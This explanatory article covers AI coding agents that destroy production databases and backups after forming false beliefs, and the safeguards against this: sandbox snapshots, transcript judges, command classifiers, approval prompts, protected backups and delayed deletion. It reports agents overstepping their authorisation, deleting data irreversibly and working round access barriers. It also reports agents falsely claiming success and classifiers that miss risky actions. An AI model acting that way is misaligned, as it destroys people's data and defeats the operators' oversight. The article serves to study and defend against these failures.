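1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
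3. It gives a second language model the user's request and a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted.
4. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, a common command for removing build files. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell what it will delete, because that depends on a settings file in the project. In one project it removes a folder that the next build will recreate, and in another it removes the source code and its history.

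The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. In SABER's 682 tasks, the obvious way to carry out a reasonable request causes harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of these tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. The other benchmark, which Wu and colleagues extended from earlier work, has 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the other systems.

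Each of the 102 tasks also had a harmless twin, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. Systems that judged only the text tended to block dangerous commands and their twins alike. When the second model worked from predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but needless blocking did not. This is good evidence for observing a command's effects. However, the harm in the second benchmark is placed where text reviewers can't see it, so SABER is the fairer comparison. Each system attempted each task only once.

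Caper would probably not have revealed the wipe in the constructed example. Caper switches off the network, because restoring a container cannot undo changes to a database on another server. The command would have failed to connect, and the second model would have learned only that a comparison had tried to reach the production address. If the database had been a file inside the container, Caper could have shown the missing data and restored it. For a remote database, a team could get the same information by running the command against a recent copy.

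### Tools that say what they found

A query can return nothing because the table is empty, the account isn't allowed to read the rows, or the tool hid an error. Postgres has security rules that silently leave out rows an account isn't allowed to see, so a full table can look empty. A missing table also looks empty if the tool catches the error and returns an empty list. Tools can prevent this confusion by giving each case its own message.

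That would not have been enough in the constructed example, because the tables really were empty. A useful result would also have included history, such as "0 rows now, 1.2 million at 14:30". The tool would have to keep its own log of row counts to report this.

Previews help in a similar way. Before the first command ran, the tool could have shown a warning that it would clear the database at the shadow address. Before the second deletion, it could have listed the thirty backups and shown that no other copy existed. A preview has to leave time to act on it, which the list that Terraform printed at DataTalks.Club did not.

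The best measurements of redesigned tools come from Aegis, a set of changes that Song and colleagues made to the tools in their five types of task without changing the agents or the models. For example, the command for changing folders now also returned the name and contents of the new folder. The tool for fetching patient records showed how many records existed and how many it had returned. The airline tool checked the booking rules and blocked changes that broke them.

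Success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 points, depending on the type of task. The average gain was 11.8 points on tasks the researchers had studied when designing the changes and 7.0 on tasks they had set aside, so 7.0 is the better estimate for new tasks.

The effect on particular failures is harder to judge, because the numbers are small. GPT-4.1 lost track of its position in one file task, down from three. Failures to find all the necessary medical records fell from ten to none, but four medical tasks now failed because the agent, with more records to read, ran out of turns or tokens. Violations of the airline's rules stayed at three.

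Song and colleagues also made some tools run the agent's likely next query in advance and return both results together. This saves time when the next step only reads data. Tool designers should not extend it to deletions, because that would remove the chance to check between steps.

### Second opinions on the transcript

Companies often ask another language model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs he used to count false successes. He measured how often a judge gave a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64. Giving it the full task specification, including requirements the agent had not seen, did not help.

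The judges seemed to rely on confident wording. They rated runs that ended with phrases like "successfully processed" as more complete, whether or not the database showed that the work had been done. Most of these judges are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a better judge would still have only the record as evidence, and in a cascade the record is misleading.

Advani got much better results from simple statistical programs that learned which words and tool calls tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on new customer-service tasks and 0.95 on new AppWorld tasks. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags were correct.

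When the best judge also flagged 10% of runs, 58% of its flags were correct, a slightly higher share than the program's. But that figure seems to come from a test set in which nearly half the runs were false successes, while the program's figures reflect a more natural share of about 7%. At 7%, only about one in ten of the judge's flags would have been correct.

The program's score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Training a simpler version on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised its score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Rewriting an admission of failure in confident language changed the verdict in 20% to 25% of cases, for both programs and judges.

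Neither method suits the constructed example well. By the time the agent's last message reported a successful clean-up, the backups would be gone. A judge that read the transcript earlier might have noticed the same address in two places, but only if it knew what the command did with the second occurrence.

### Warning signs during a run

Sometimes an agent writes down evidence against its own plan and then ignores it. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) look for runs in which the agent explicitly mentions a conflict and then acts as though it had settled the matter, without gathering more information, arguing for one side or changing its plan. In one run, an agent searching for lost database records wrote several times that the log file it needed was missing, then continued the search by checking the same database again.

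Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen model. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). On 43 runs by a Gemma model, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting words such as "but" and "however" in the Qwen runs separated failures from successes about as well as the flags did. Nobody checked the flags against human judgements, so they may partly reflect how hard a task was.

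The warning also comes late. In failed runs that Claude flagged, the first flag typically appeared more than 80% of the way through. For the Qwen model, a median of nine steps remained. That would be enough to save the backups if the flag stopped the run at once, but Pandya and colleagues analysed finished transcripts and did not test this.

In the constructed example, the agent would have shown strained coherence if it had written, "It is odd that someone pays for a month of backups of an unused database," and deleted the backups anyway. If it had written only that the backups were unnecessary, there would have been nothing to flag, because the method can only catch agents that notice a contradiction and carry on.

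Other researchers try to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. Pandya and colleagues cite poor results. On TRAIL, a 2025 collection of 148 runs with 841 labelled errors, leading models scored about 11%. On Who&When, where the task is to find the step that made a group of agents fail, even strong reasoning models identified it less than 10% of the time. Newer models may be better, but the task is difficult even for people who know the outcome. In the constructed example, deleting the backups looks more suspicious than the comparison command that started the trouble.

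### Reviewing the command itself

A reviewer may be able to stop a destructive command without discovering the false belief behind it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that decides whether a command may run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A quick first pass flags suspicious commands, and a slower second pass reasons about them.

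Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not approved overwriting the project's shared history.

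The request in the constructed example is similarly vague. The developer asked the agent to tidy an expensive hosting account and did not mention backups, so a strict reviewer should block the deletion even without information about the wipe.

If the developer had written "delete the backups of any database we never used", the deletion would have been authorised as long as the agent was right that the database was never used. The classifier could not have checked this, because Anthropic hides tool outputs and the agent's explanations from it. It does this to keep malicious text in a file, or a persuasive argument by the agent, from influencing the decision, but this also hides the row counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the user's environment.

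According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the auto mode classifier now gets the current state of a project before it reviews a git command that could discard unsaved work. A similar rule for backups could show the classifier what the newest backup contains and whether the live database still holds the same data.

Precise rules also help models detect risky commands. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 small, fast models that return probabilities instead of text, along with two ordinary language models. The models judged whether artificial tool calls matched rules, such as one covering commands that permanently delete data. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, Jev 1.14, one of the models, detected 89.3% of the matches and falsely flagged 30.6% of the harmless commands. When Beno added examples of what each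 rule did and did not cover, detection rose to 98.2% and false alarms fell to 4.8%.

Beno works for a company that sells this kind of review, and language models wrote and labelled the test commands. The false alarm rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because many of his commands were harmless but designed to look dangerous. When Beno cut 20 very long commands to their first 16 kilobytes, detection by ten of the models fell from 100% to 65.2%. Such a reviewer should therefore reject any command it can't read in full.

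His test measures whether a model recognises what a command does, which is easier than deciding whether the agent should run it. A model could correctly identify deleting the backups as permanent but miss that they were the last copy. The rule would then have to send the decision to someone who could check whether other copies exist.

### A rare error among many harmless commands

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if destructive errors are rare. Suppose 100 of every million commands are destructive errors. At Anthropic's measured rates, the classifier would block 83 of them, along with 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless commands, or about 4,000. Only about 2% of its blocks would be justified.

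| Frequency of destructive errors | Errors stopped per million commands | Errors missed | Harmless commands stopped | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The frequencies are assumptions, and the calculation assumes that the miss rate from those 52 cases applies to every destructive error. The miss rate may be higher for honest mistakes like the one in the constructed example, where the missing fact is in a tool output.

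Whether 4,000 false alarms matter depends on who handles them. In Claude Code, a refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. A person is brought in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each false alarm delays the agent by a minute, the delays add up to about 67 hours of machine time over a million commands, which is worthwhile if it prevents 83 destructive errors. If the software sent every alarm to a person instead, 49 out of 50 would be false, and people would soon learn to approve them without looking.

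A second check can reduce the number of alarms that reach a person if it uses new information. Suppose the software looks for live data with no other copy, and finds it in 95% of the real errors and 2% of the false alarms. It would then pass on about 79 real errors and 80 false alarms per million commands, so the developer would see 159 alarms instead of 4,083. Running the same classifier again on the same text would help much less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

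### When to stop and ask

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents proceed too readily, a tendency they call compliance bias, because their training and tests reward finished tasks. They cite earlier research which found that tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops to ask and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They want tests to reward an agent for stopping when it lacks something it needs.

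Under their proposal, the agent or its software blocks the next tool call and names the missing information or approval. It then asks the user a specific question, runs one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. The check is limited so that an uncertain agent doesn't search indefinitely. Their test software repeats a query up to five times, half a second apart.

The test covered 120 simulated situations in which an agent should stop and 24 in which it had everything it needed. The next table shows results for four of the seven models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of unsafe actions blocked and the second is the share of safe tasks completed.

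| Model | No special policy | Written instruction to be careful | Checks in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o and Claude stop almost every time, even when the user had clearly approved the action. The software checks worked better because they looked for specific missing items. But there were only 24 safe tasks, so a result of 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 98%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that vague instructions can backfire than of how well the checks would work in practice.

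The checks would not necessarily have saved the backups. They test whether required fields are present, whether some part of the system's state is as expected, and whether the user has authorised the action. If the developer had approved removing unused backups and the software checked only that the backups existed, every check would have passed. Someone would have had to add a check on what the backups contained.

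Users can also make their wishes clearer from the start. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents on harmless requests that they can complete without exceeding their instructions. Given a tidy-up request, three of four agents deleted an old settings file. When the researchers removed a statement of consent from the prompts, Claude Code's rate of exceeding its instructions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A short list of what the agent may and may not remove therefore seems worth writing, although it can't cover hazards nobody has thought of.

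Asking for approval helps only if the person considers the request. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

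The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six of the 116 it allowed, so a distracted person added little protection where the classifier had failed.

Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk. People guarding a production database would probably be more careful, and Anthropic still recommends that they review important changes to production themselves. But the decline over a session is a convincing reason to ask rarely. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of commands. They may also reject plans for other reasons, such as disliking the design.

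An agent can roughly estimate the expected benefit of asking a question by multiplying the chance that the action is a mistake, the loss it would cause, and the chance that the person catches it. In the constructed example, the agent has a 4% chance of destroying data worth $500,000. Even if the person catches only 13.6% of mistakes, asking is worth about $2,700, far more than a few minutes of a developer's time. For a command with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 loss, the same question is worth less than a cent.

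A confirmation prompt can help the developer catch the agent's mistake if it includes evidence of that mistake. "Delete 30 backups?" is easy to approve out of habit. "The database is empty, but last night's backup holds 1.2 million rows. Delete all 30 backups?" shows the developer what the agent missed, but the software has to open the backup before it can include the row count.

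## Limiting what an undetected false belief can destroy

Sometimes every check fails, and the agent still believes that the database was always empty. It will then try to delete the backups. Whether the data survive depends on what the agent's credentials allow, how long the provider keeps deleted data, and whether another copy exists elsewhere. These protections work even if nobody notices the mistake before the command runs.

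### Backups the agent cannot delete

A database and its backup can be lost together in two ways. If the backup shares the database's lifecycle, deleting the database also deletes the backup, as happened at DataTalks.Club. If the same credentials control both, an agent can delete each of them. In the constructed example, the agent deletes the backups with a separate command, so protecting them would require credentials that cannot delete backups, not just a separate lifecycle. Neither measure corrects the agent's false belief, but each can let a copy of the data survive the harmful action at the end of the cascade.

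In the post he wrote as alexeyondata, Grigorev describes the protections he began adding while he waited for AWS to recover his database.

| Change | What it would do in a repeat of the accident | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backups outside Terraform, some of them in S3, Amazon's file storage | `terraform destroy` removes the database but not these copies | An agent with access to the copies deletes them with another command |
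| Versioning in S3 | Earlier versions survive when someone deletes or overwrites a backup | Someone with enough access deletes the old versions too |
| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | The attempt to delete the database fails | The agent switches the protection off |
| State file in S3 | Terraform finds the existing platform and builds no duplicates | `terraform destroy` still covers everything in the shared setup |
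| Nightly restore with a test query | A recently tested copy is ready to take over | The test accepts an empty table |

Grigorev calls moving the state file the most important change. It would stop the same accident at the start, but it does not make `terraform destroy` safer while the two projects share one setup.

He also concedes that anyone can turn deletion protection off from the command line. An agent that is sure it is removing duplicates has a reason to do so, since the protection looks like an obstacle to a legitimate job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a test of how often agents try to get round obstacles. Each run started just after the agent had met a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of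 the situations were low-stakes, so the rates may not apply to a production database. Still, a protection that the agent can remove by itself is weaker than one that needs somebody else's password to remove.

Deletion protection also covers only the database server, not its contents. An agent with the database password can still empty every table, as Wisp's agent did.

### An untested backup is another unverified belief

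A backup job's success message shows that the job stored a file, but not that anyone can restore a working database from that file.

Suppose a backup job has a 1% chance each month of breaking without an error. After two years without a test, the chance that it has broken is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. With a nightly test, the team would discover the failure within about a day.

Grigorev's test runs automatically. About an hour after AWS makes its nightly backup, a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a query that counts the rows in the `email` table. If the query works, the program stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and then deletes the copy from the previous night.

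As Grigorev describes it, the test confirms that the database can answer a query, but a count query on an empty table also succeeds, returning zero. If an agent emptied the tables at 11 PM, the routine would restore an empty database, accept it, and delete the previous night's copy, which still had the data. His other backups might survive, but the routine would have destroyed a good copy after wrongly accepting the new one. A simple fix is to compare the count with the previous night's and keep the old copy if the number has fallen sharply.

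Any system that deletes its oldest backups has the same problem. If nobody notices a wipe, a team that keeps seven nightly backups loses its last good one about a week later.

### Delayed deletion

A provider can also wait before it carries out a deletion. This does not stop the agent from taking the harmful step, but for a while the step is no longer irreversible. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how Railway does this for volumes:

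1. Railway marks the volume for deletion 48 hours later.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the end of the 48 hours.
4. It restores the volume if someone has cancelled, and otherwise deletes it permanently.

If the process fails, Railway removes the mark and reports the failure, so the data stays in place. In the post's code, however, a request that does not specify a delay deletes the volume immediately.

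At least one other customer besides PocketOS discovered that the delay did not cover the API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user asks for data from a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, and a Railway employee replies that the deletion was permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to deletions through the API too. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups.

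This delay would have saved PocketOS a terrible weekend, since Crane knew about the deletion almost immediately. In other cases, it helps only if someone notices in time. If there is an even chance each day that someone notices a mistaken deletion, a 48-hour delay is long enough to catch 75% of them, and a seven-day delay 99%. The email to administrators improves those odds because it reaches people who have not been reading the agent's reports. But the delay applies only to deleting a volume, so a command that empties the tables on the volume, as at Wisp, would still take effect at once.

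Delayed deletion can also create a false belief. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported as a bug that Railway kept confirming it had deleted a volume but still listed it. The user tried the command line and the API, then attached the volume to a new service and deleted that service. The original deletion had worked, and Railway was keeping the volume for its 48-hour retention period. The user wrote that a message such as "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" would have ended the investigation at the first attempt instead of the fifth. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), another customer made the same mistake.

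Both users did a sensible read-back check but drew the wrong conclusion from it. An agent could do the same, and might then try a broader command that deletes something else. It could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that recoverable data are gone for good. According to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a volume waiting for deletion is effectively frozen and is recovered through a link in the email to administrators, so an agent that cannot read that email could easily make this mistake.

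### Keeping the agent out of production

Removing the agent's ability to change production prevents the destructive action that starts a cascade, whereas backups and delays limit the damage at the end.

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes a separation in which the agent can change the development database but reads live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Replit introduced the separation as a beta feature for new apps and planned to extend it to everyone.

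With access like this, the copy in the constructed example would have been read-only, so the comparison command could not have cleared it. The agent would have received an error instead of a misleading success.

Changes to table layout still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of production, and waits for the user's approval. But if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, the column's data are lost. Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days in case the user deleted it by mistake.

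Some users dislike keeping the development and production databases separate. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one calls the separation "honestly a little annoying" for an app under active development. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, and a third reports having the agent write a script that copies development data into production. Either workaround again gives the agent a way to damage live data.

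### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases have long offered transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or none do. An agent's task often involves several systems that don't share a transaction. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long job into small transactions and gives each a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

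*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea for agents. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. STRATUS divides repair work into short transactions and lists every action. A separate undo agent reverses a transaction's actions if a score for the severity of the system's problems shows that the transaction should not stand. *POLAR* objects that people can examine these systems' undo steps only after the steps have run, and proposes working them out in advance.

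*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises systems that rely on a language model to work out the recovery, because the model has to decide what to undo after several failures and retries, when the record is long and confusing. An agent with a false belief about its own actions is even worse off, because it would leave the destructive command off its list of things to reverse.

*Cordon* (2026) holds back effects outside the agent's own workspace. The software records them, checks the task as a whole, and then either releases the approved effects or blocks them and restores the local files. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the rule for such a decision, which is that a task takes permanent effect only if it has met its conditions and broken none of the rules about what must stay true. Otherwise, the software reverses the agent's actions or compensates for them.

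All of these systems need something to trigger the undo, and in a cascade the agent has no reason to trigger it because it thinks everything went well. In the constructed example, a rule that checked only the layout would accept the empty database and make the wipe permanent. A rule that checked row counts would detect the wipe, and the software could then restore the data from a snapshot if it had taken one beforehand. Delaying the deletion of the backups until the end of the task would also help, because a final check could still open them.

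Sorting actions by how reversible they are has the same weakness. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has a class for actions that do not change the world and so never need undoing. An agent that thinks `migrate diff` only compares two layouts would put the command in that class. The software therefore needs its own list of what each command can do.

There is still little evidence on how well any of this works for agents. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) include any way to roll something back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design furthest from what current production software can do. Caper's measured results cover one isolated container, not a task involving a remote database, an email service and a payment company.

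### What an undo leaves behind

Some actions have a compensating action that is not a true inverse.

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Send a correction | People have read the original |
| Charge a card | Refund the payment | The customer was without the money for some days |
| Publish a password | Replace the password | Anyone who used it in the meantime may have copied data |
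| Wipe a database | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup are missing |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes classifying actions before the agent starts as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last kind. It also notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require changing the others' work.

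People keep using a system after an agent has damaged it. At Wisp, returning customers received new accounts in the empty database, and restoring an old backup over it would have deleted those accounts. Suppose an agent wipes an online shop's database at 14:00, the team notices at 18:00, and the last backup is from 02:00. Restoring that backup directly loses twelve hours of orders from before the wipe and four hours from after it. The team can save the later orders by copying the current database first. To recover the earlier ones, it needs a continuous log of changes or an outside record, such as the payment company's.

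A rollback can also do harm when there was nothing to repair. An agent might connect to an empty test database by mistake, see zero rows, and conclude that it has wiped production. It could then restore last night's backup over an intact live database and destroy a day's orders. Replit warns that a restore affects the whole database and can replace newer data. Because a restore can destroy data, it needs the same checks as a deletion.

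The safest way to restore a backup is to load it into a new database beside the old one, as Grigorev's nightly routine does. Someone can then compare the two before switching over. If the agent was wrong about the wipe, the mistake wastes only a little time and storage.

### Training models to preserve other people's work

Developers also try to make the models themselves more careful, which could prevent the destructive action at either step of a cascade. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked, and rewarded it for not undoing them.

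OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models. The avoidance column measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The other two columns come from harder tests in which the model must remove its own changes after a long period of work, without touching the user's. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
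|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The reversion tests are more relevant to cascades, because the agent has to know which changes it made. The agent at DataTalks.Club had a similar task when it tried to delete only the duplicates. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on avoidance but almost always failed at reversion, so a model can learn to leave a user's edits alone without learning to undo its own changes. Even GPT-5.5 managed a perfect reversion only about half the time.

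OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the avoidance score fell slightly, from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but relied on training instead for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44 on a combined measure, which requires the model to finish a difficult task without overwriting anything it should have kept. OpenAI planted the conflicting changes in these tests, so Sol's avoidance score of 0.83 does not mean that it overwrites data in 17% of ordinary tasks.

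Users nevertheless reported serious losses after the release. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, mentions one person who lost nearly every file on his computer during a clean-up and another who lost a production database. He argues that the remedy is a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach, because every reported deletion happened with full access and no sandbox. This evidence is suggestive, but its strength depends on how many people used full access. If 80% of the people who gave Sol such tasks had granted it full access, and the sandbox made no difference, there would be a 51% chance that three random cases, the number Vaughan names, all came from that group.

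The figures for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, come from a different kind of test, in which agents use email, browsers and other office software. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy that told them when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for all four tested, including the smallest, so on this measure the policy improved the older models as much as a new generation of training did.

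A score of zero does not prove that a model is safe. A model with no failures in 500 independent runs, for example, could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also designed, ran and reported all of these tests. None of them measured what a model does with the backups after it has unknowingly emptied a database.

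### Models, infrastructure or operators

People who have studied these accidents disagree about where most of the effort should go. OpenAI calls model alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. The best argument for this view is that a careful model is careful everywhere, including on the many unprotected systems. Barriers also work less well against an agent that looks for ways round them, as the one at PocketOS did.

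Railway puts more weight on infrastructure. Abdelwahab argues that providers should make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. He observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake will stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. Techzine similarly argues that instructions to a model guarantee nothing without limits that the provider can enforce. Such limits protect against mistakes by any model, and by people who type the wrong address, but each covers only certain routes, as the table shows.

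| Case | Read-only access to production | Backups with a separate lifecycle | 48-hour delay for deleting volumes and backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisp | Prevents the wipe | Help to restore the data | No help, because the agent cleared tables |
| DataTalks.Club | Prevents the deletion | Survive it | Makes it reversible |
| PocketOS | Prevents it only if no stronger token is within reach | Survive it | Makes it reversible |
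| Constructed example | Prevents the wipe | No help if the agent can delete them separately | Saves the backups if someone notices in time |

Grigorev blames himself, and his case shows why operators matter. They choose the credentials, decide whether an agent may run commands unattended, and know which data they could replace. Grigorev had a plan for rebuilding the records of his current course, but those of older courses would have been lost permanently, which no model or cloud provider could have known. However, holding operators responsible demands the most from the people with the least experience. Abdelwahab notes that many of Railway's customers now arrive through an agent and are not engineers. They are unlikely to set up a nightly restore test.

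Vanlightly points out that the agents in the Replit and Gemini CLI incidents failed twice, first by breaking something and then by being unable to repair it. He wants companies to plan for recovery from the start. That seems right for cascades, where the second failure often does more damage. In practice, companies combine the approaches. According to *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, a brief secondary report, OpenAI responded to the deletions with new instructions, stricter checks on risky commands and more safety training.

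The case for relying on infrastructure is strongest for permanent data loss, provided that the agent cannot reach the backups. Suppose an agent wipes a database in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a tested backup fails 1% of the time. Data is then permanently lost in one of every 100,000 tasks. Training that makes wipes ten times rarer reduces this to one in a million. But if the agent can also delete the backups, and does so after half of its wipes, the rate is about one in 20,000 even after that training. With these invented numbers, removing the agent's permission to delete backups reduces permanent losses about fiftyfold, while the training reduces them tenfold.
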